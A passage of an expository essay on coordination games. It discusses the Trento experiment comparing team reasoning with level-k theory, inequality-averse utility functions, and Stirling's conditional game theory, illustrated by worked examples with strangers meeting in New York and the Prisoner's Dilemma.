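In the first two games, most players chose a slice that gave them less than they might have got from another slice, which the level-k model doesn't predict. In the third game, the odd slice was worth more to player 1 and no less to player 2 than in the first game, yet far fewer people chose it. The odd slice paid both players equally only in the first two games.

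### Eighteen games in Trento

Faillo and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which features of a game produce each kind of reasoning. In it, 126 undergraduates at the University of Trento each played 18 games with changing anonymous partners and learned no results until the end. They earned an average of €6.23 from one randomly chosen game, plus €3 for taking part.

Each game showed three circles of the same colour, with payoffs for "you" and "the other". The first two circles paid the same amounts, in some games with the players' roles reversed, and the third was different. A pair got the amounts in a circle if both chose it, and nothing otherwise. The payoffs always made the third circle best for a team that couldn't tell the first two apart. These are eight of the games:

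| First two circles (€) | Third circle (€) | Chose the third circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 5.6% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 43.7% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |
| 12, 9 and 9, 12 | 11, 10 | 69.0% |
| 11, 10 and 10, 11 | 12, 9 | 19.8% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 17.5% |

In the first six games, level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose the third circle. In the second game, for example, a level-1 player chooses the circle that would give her 10, a level-2 player chooses the one that would give the other player 10, and higher levels alternate between the two. Yet 69 per cent of players chose the third circle, which gave them 9 each. Reducing one player's 9 to 8 cut this to 5.6 per cent, although the third circle was still much the best for a team. It gave the pair 17 for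 certain, while choosing between the other two at random gave an average of 9.5.

For each of the 18 games, Faillo and colleagues counted a theory as successful if the share of players choosing the third circle differed from one third in the direction the theory predicted. Team reasoning passed this lenient test in 11 games and level-k theory in 12. In the nine games where they made opposite predictions, team reasoning was right in four and level-k theory in five. Both failed in the last two games in the table.

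More people chose the third circle when it paid both players equally, and fewer chose it when each of the other circles was at least as good for both players and better for at least one. Faillo and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to see themselves as doing their part in a joint action when everyone benefits equally. They also suggest that some people don't notice how hard it is to coordinate on one of two similar options, and so overlook a worse option that stands out.

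Most participants followed team reasoning in some games and level-k theory in others, so the differences between games don't come from a fixed division between team reasoners and individual maximisers. The data showed no clear types, except perhaps a group of less than 10 per cent who always reasoned as a team.

Another explanation keeps team reasoning but assumes that some team members are naive. They aim for the outcome that would be best for the pair and forget that the two players might choose different circles. Sophisticated team members who expect this will avoid the third circle too. Faillo and colleagues accept that such a model could fit the main patterns in the Trento results, but it wouldn't explain why small conflicts of interest weaken the effect of labels in other experiments.

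Other games avoid this problem because they have no similar options to confuse. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tests team reasoning against best replies to a random opponent in games where both players agree on the best outcome, but failing to coordinate on it can leave them with low payoffs. A level-k reasoner would play safe in these games. According to Faillo and colleagues, the results support team reasoning, but the evidence from *Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) is harder to interpret. Some players in those larger games reasoned as a team, but many seemed to choose at random or ignore the other player's reasoning, perhaps because the payoff tables were too complicated.

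### Whether a different utility function would fit

These experiments compare theories that assign particular payoffs to the players, usually the money they receive. A best-reply reasoner who also cares about equality might choose differently. Suppose a player's utility is her own money minus 1.5 times the difference between the two amounts:

$$u = \text{own} - 1.5\,|\text{own} - \text{other}|.$$

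A circle that pays her 10 and the other player 9 is then worth 8.5, while 9 each is worth 9, so a level-1 player chooses the third circle in the second game of the table. If the third circle pays 9 and 8, it is worth at most 7.5 and she avoids it. In 16 of the 18 games, this function predicts that both players at level 1 will make the same decision about whether to choose the third circle. The majority did as predicted in all 16, although in one game only by 50.8 to 49.2 per cent. The function is right about the two games that both theories failed to explain, and about the majority in all four pie games.

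This function was chosen to fit results already known, and there are good reasons to doubt it. It implies that someone would give up a euro just to avoid having one more than the other person, even though no one would benefit. Faillo and colleagues reject the same explanation for this reason, citing the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who call such a preference "very implausible". An experimenter could test for this preference directly by letting one person choose between the two payments without having to match anyone else's choice.

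The function also fails in an experiment by Zoë Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen, cited by Faillo and colleagues, in which the two players could receive 6 and 7, 7 and 6, or 5 each. The function gives at most 5.5 for the unequal options and 5 for the equal one, but 77.8 per cent of players chose the equal one. A dislike of inequality cannot explain why most players chose the 9 in the Amsterdam game with four 10s and a 9, because every option paid both players the same amount.

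A utility function could still explain the Amsterdam choices by including a bonus for choosing the option that the pair can identify unambiguously. Such a function, like those discussed earlier, depends on the player's own move as well as the money. If the bonus can vary freely from game to game, the function will fit any choices. Choices can therefore refute a utility function that an experimenter has fixed in advance, but they can't rule out every utility function.

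Faillo and colleagues describe a study by van Elten and Penczynski, who had players send written recommendations to other players and classified the reasoning in them. Very few messages mentioned the difficulty of coordinating on one of two similar options. This fits the low number of players who chose 9 each over two chances of 10, and suggests that many of the others never thought of the team's best plan, rather than considering it and rejecting it.

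## Utilities that depend on other players' preferences

In the experiments, the researchers had to fix each player's payoffs before they could say what a theory predicted. Wynn Stirling, an electrical engineer at Brigham Young University, objects to fixing preferences in advance. In his conditional game theory, players still have utility functions, but a player's utilities can depend on what other players prefer.

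*Team agency and conditional games* (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019) gives the example of a company chair who consults her board about a risky takeover. If she sends out the details a week early, the members may arrive with settled opinions. If she first presents the details at the meeting, the members can watch one another while they make up their minds, so some members' preferences may depend on those of others.

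### Individual performance and group coordination

Stirling (2011), in *Conditional Game Theory*, calls an ordinary utility function "categorical" because it ranks outcomes regardless of what anyone else prefers. He thinks such functions suit competition between separate interests but leave out any notion of what is good for a group. He also objects to adding up the players' utilities, because the analyst then imposes a group preference from outside instead of deriving it from how the members influence each other.

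Stirling and Tummolini (2018), in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, distinguish performance (how well individuals do) from coordination (how well the members of a group function together). A football team needs both, since good organisation is useless if nobody tries to score. On this definition, even tennis opponents coordinate, because they oppose each other systematically.

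Stirling overstates part of the complaint in claiming that categorical utilities are compatible only with self-interest. The fair-minded Sarah in *Golden Balls* had a categorical utility function and cared about Steven. Stirling and Tummolini accept that a fixed payoff function can be altruistic. Their remaining objection is that it can't respond to other players' preferences.

### Building a function for the group

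The construction starts with a network in which an arrow from player 1 to player 2 means that player 1's preferences influence player 2's. The original theory allows no loops, so at least one player has no incoming arrows and keeps a categorical utility function.

Every other player needs a utility function for each hypothesis about what the players who influence them want. A hypothesis names the strategy profile that a player most prefers. Under the hypothesis that player 1 most prefers the profile $a_1$, player 2's utility for the profile $a_2$ is $u_{2|1}(a_2 \mid a_1)$.

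Stirling normalises the utilities so that none is negative and, under each hypothesis, they add up to 1. A utility of 0.8 then means that the player gives one option 80 per cent of a fixed total of utility. The utilities look like probabilities, but they don't measure how likely anything is to happen.

The group's function is the product of the individual ones:

$$U(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a_i \mid a_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}),$$

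where pa(*i*) stands for the players with arrows to player *i*. This is the formula for the joint probability of several events that depend on one another. Here a high value means that the players' wishes fit together well. For example, two people approaching a doorway from opposite sides can pass if both keep left or both keep right. If one wants both to keep left and the other wants both to keep right, Stirling and Tummolini count them as more coordinated than if one wanted to pass and the other wanted a collision.

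Since each player controls only their own move, the next step keeps player *i*'s own move $a_{ii}$ from each profile $a_i$ and sums *U* over everything else. The result is a function *w* of one move per player, which Stirling and Tummolini call the social utility. Summing again, over the other players' moves, gives each player an individual utility:

$$w_i(a_{ii}) = \sum_{\text{others' moves}} w(a_{11},\dots,a_{nn}).$$

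### The New York meeting with influence

Suppose stranger 1 leans towards Grand Central, with a utility of 0.7 for going there and 0.3 for the Empire State Building. Stranger 2 is inclined to want what he wants. To keep the example small, let each hypothesis cover only where stranger 1 himself wants to go:

| If stranger 1 favours | Stranger 2's utility for Grand Central | Stranger 2's utility for Empire State |
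|---|---|---|
| Grand Central | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Empire State | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying gives the social utility. For both going to Grand Central it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The totals in the margins are the individual utilities:

| | Stranger 2: Grand Central | Stranger 2: Empire State | Stranger 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stranger 1: Grand Central** | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| **Stranger 1: Empire State** | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
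| **Stranger 2's utility** | 0.59 | 0.41 | |

The social utility is highest when both go to Grand Central, and each stranger's individual utility is also highest there. Stirling calls this a consensus choice.

In the ordinary payoff table, stranger 2's best move depends on where stranger 1 goes. Her new individual utilities are 0.59 and 0.41 wherever he goes, so only the social utility still represents her wish to meet him. If both strangers used the social utility as their payoff, meeting at the Empire State Building would still be an equilibrium, because each would get 0.27 there and less by switching alone.

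The preference for Grand Central comes entirely from stranger 1's initial leaning. If he were indifferent and stranger 2 simply adopted his preference, both meetings would have a social utility of 0.5, and the strangers would again have no reason to choose one over the other. Stranger 2 also has to know stranger 1's leaning, which is hard if they have never been in contact.

The players' preferences don't always produce a consensus. In Stirling's example, three people buy a car together, and one chooses the model, one the manufacturer and one the colour. A green domestic convertible has the highest social utility, 0.207, but the person choosing the manufacturer prefers a foreign one by 0.51 to 0.49. Stirling adds a negotiation procedure based on what each person could guarantee, which leads to a green foreign convertible, with a social utility of 0.189. The theory can also require a lot of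 information. Ordinary utility functions for the three buyers need 24 numbers, while fully general conditional ones need 584. Stirling reduces this to 20 by assuming that each buyer cares about only some of the features.

### Hi-Lo again

Hofmeyr and Ross claim that conditional game theory explains why people choose High in Hi-Lo. In their version, each hypothesis is a whole strategy profile. Suppose stranger 1 assigns a utility of 2/3 to both choosing High, 1/3 to both choosing Low and 0 to missing each other. Stranger 2 gives all her utility to whichever meeting he favours. Summing the group function over stranger 1's profiles then gives her utilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 too. The final payoff table is therefore the original divided by three, and both meetings are still equilibria.

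High follows only if the strangers use a rule other than best replies. They could choose the profile with the highest social utility, but then they would be choosing among profiles instead of moves, as team reasoners do. Or each could choose the move with the highest individual utility, which is 2/3 for High and 1/3 for Low. But this utility is a sum over the other player's moves, so it ranks one's own moves just as a level-1 player facing a random opponent does, and that player already chose High without conditional utilities.

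### Measuring the capacity to coordinate

If neither stranger influenced the other, the social utility of each profile would be the product of their individual utilities. Stirling and Tummolini treat the difference between the actual social utility and this product as a measure of social dependence, and suggest that groups with more social dependence are better able to coordinate. The social utility of both strangers going to Grand Central is 0.56, whereas the product is 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.413.

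Stirling, in *Theory of Social Choice on Networks* (2016), has a coordination index, and an appendix covers entropy and mutual information. Mutual information is the standard way to combine such differences into a single number:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} w(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{w(x,y)}{w_1(x)\,w_2(y)}.$$

It is about 0.33 bits for the strangers. It would be 0 without influence, and 1 if stranger 1 were indifferent and stranger 2 always adopted his preference.

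This measures how strongly the strangers' preferences are linked, not how likely they are to meet. Swapping the two columns of stranger 2's utilities, so that she is inclined to avoid stranger 1, would still give 0.33 bits. Two people who independently insist on Grand Central would score 0, although they would always meet. The measure fits a definition under which tennis opponents coordinate, but it's a poor guide to whether people who want to meet will succeed.

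### Whether utilities can follow the rules of probability

Stirling derives the product formula from a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946 about probability. He assumes that a group's utility depends only on the utilities of its parts, and that combining three parts in a different order makes no difference. If *F* is the rule for combining two numbers, this requires

$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z)).$$

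Both multiplication and addition satisfy this equation. The requirement that the group's utilities add up to 1 excludes simple addition, so the argument relies heavily on the normalisation.

Stirling says that normalising loses no generality, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities allow any positive rescaling and any added constant. But adding a constant before normalising can change the result. Stranger 1's utilities of 0.7 and 0.3 describe the same preferences between lotteries as 0.55 and 0.45, since with only two options all that matters is which number is higher. With the second pair, stranger 2's utility for Grand Central becomes

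$$0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.485,$$

and her utility for the Empire State Building becomes 0.515. If each follows their individual utility, the strangers now miss each other, although neither has changed their mind about anything. The numbers must therefore measure something beyond preferences under risk, perhaps how strongly stranger 1 feels, and the theory would need a separate way to measure that.

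The theory also requires the group function to be the same whichever player the analyst starts with. Hofmeyr and Ross use Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, to work out how a player influences those who influence them. If stranger 2 favours Grand Central, stranger 1's utility for it is 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95. If she favours the Empire State Building, it is 0.14/0.41, or about 0.34. This makes sense for probabilities, because her preference is evidence of his, but it doesn't show that her preference influences his. For example, an employee who adopts the boss's opinions gives us evidence of those opinions without changing them.

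Stirling and Tummolini also argue that only the rules of probability prevent a player from being subjugated. A player is subjugated if the group function always ranks that player's favourite profile below the alternatives, whatever the others favour. They compare this to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which someone is certain to lose money. But adding up the players' utilities also prevents subjugation, since a higher utility for one player then always counts in favour of a profile. Avoiding subjugation is a reasonable aim, but it isn't a reason to choose multiplication over addition.

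### Influence in a circle

Friends usually influence each other, but the original theory doesn't allow influence to run in both directions. *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) allows such loops by letting the players adjust to each other repeatedly until their utilities stop changing.

Suppose stranger 1 now has a utility of 0.9 for Grand Central if stranger 2 favours it, and 0.4 if she favours the Empire State Building. Let *x* and *y* be the two strangers' utilities for Grand Central. Then

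$$x = 0.4 + 0.5y, \qquad y = 0.1 + 0.7x.$$

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.69 and *y* ≈ 0.58, and repeated adjustment converges to it from any starting point. The initial utilities do not affect the solution, so no player needs a categorical preference.

The method relies on a theorem about Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The theorem applies if, after enough rounds, every option has some effect on every other. It does not apply to two people who care only about agreeing. If each fully adopts the other's preference, then *x* = *y*, and any shared value is stable. If one copies and the other does the opposite, as in matching pennies, their preferences cycle unless they start evenly balanced. The method therefore gives a unique answer only when at least one player's preference does not depend entirely on the other's.

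Ross and colleagues also simulated a game in which four players can contribute to a common fund and the norm is for each to give $25. Under one set of assumptions about influence, the players followed the norm 4,653 times, compared with 126 times without influence. Under another set, they followed it 147 times with influence and 105 times without. Ross and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept, and the size of the effect clearly depends on the assumptions.

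### Writing down the final payoffs at the start

Hofmeyr and Ross's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what conditioning can change. Player 1 prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, and player 2 prefers the reverse. But if player 1 favours mutual cooperation, player 2 gives all her utility to it as well. With one set of their numbers, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

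| Moves of players 1 and 2 | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.69 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.18 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| Both defect | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.13 |

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium without influence. Adding influence makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium as well, because player 2 is assumed to stop wanting to exploit someone who wants to cooperate.

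An economist who shared Binmore's view of payoffs could have started with the last column, and Hofmeyr and Ross accept that an ordinary game with the altered payoffs describes the same behaviour. Redescribing each outcome to include what player 1 wanted as well as what happened would also work, because player 2 could then have a fixed utility function that depends on both.

Conditional utilities are more useful than final payoffs when preferences might change. If stranger 1 came to favor the Empire State Building by 0.7 to 0.3, stranger 2's utility for Grand Central would fall from 0.59 to 0.31. An analyst can calculate that change from stranger 2's conditional utilities, but not from the final payoffs alone.
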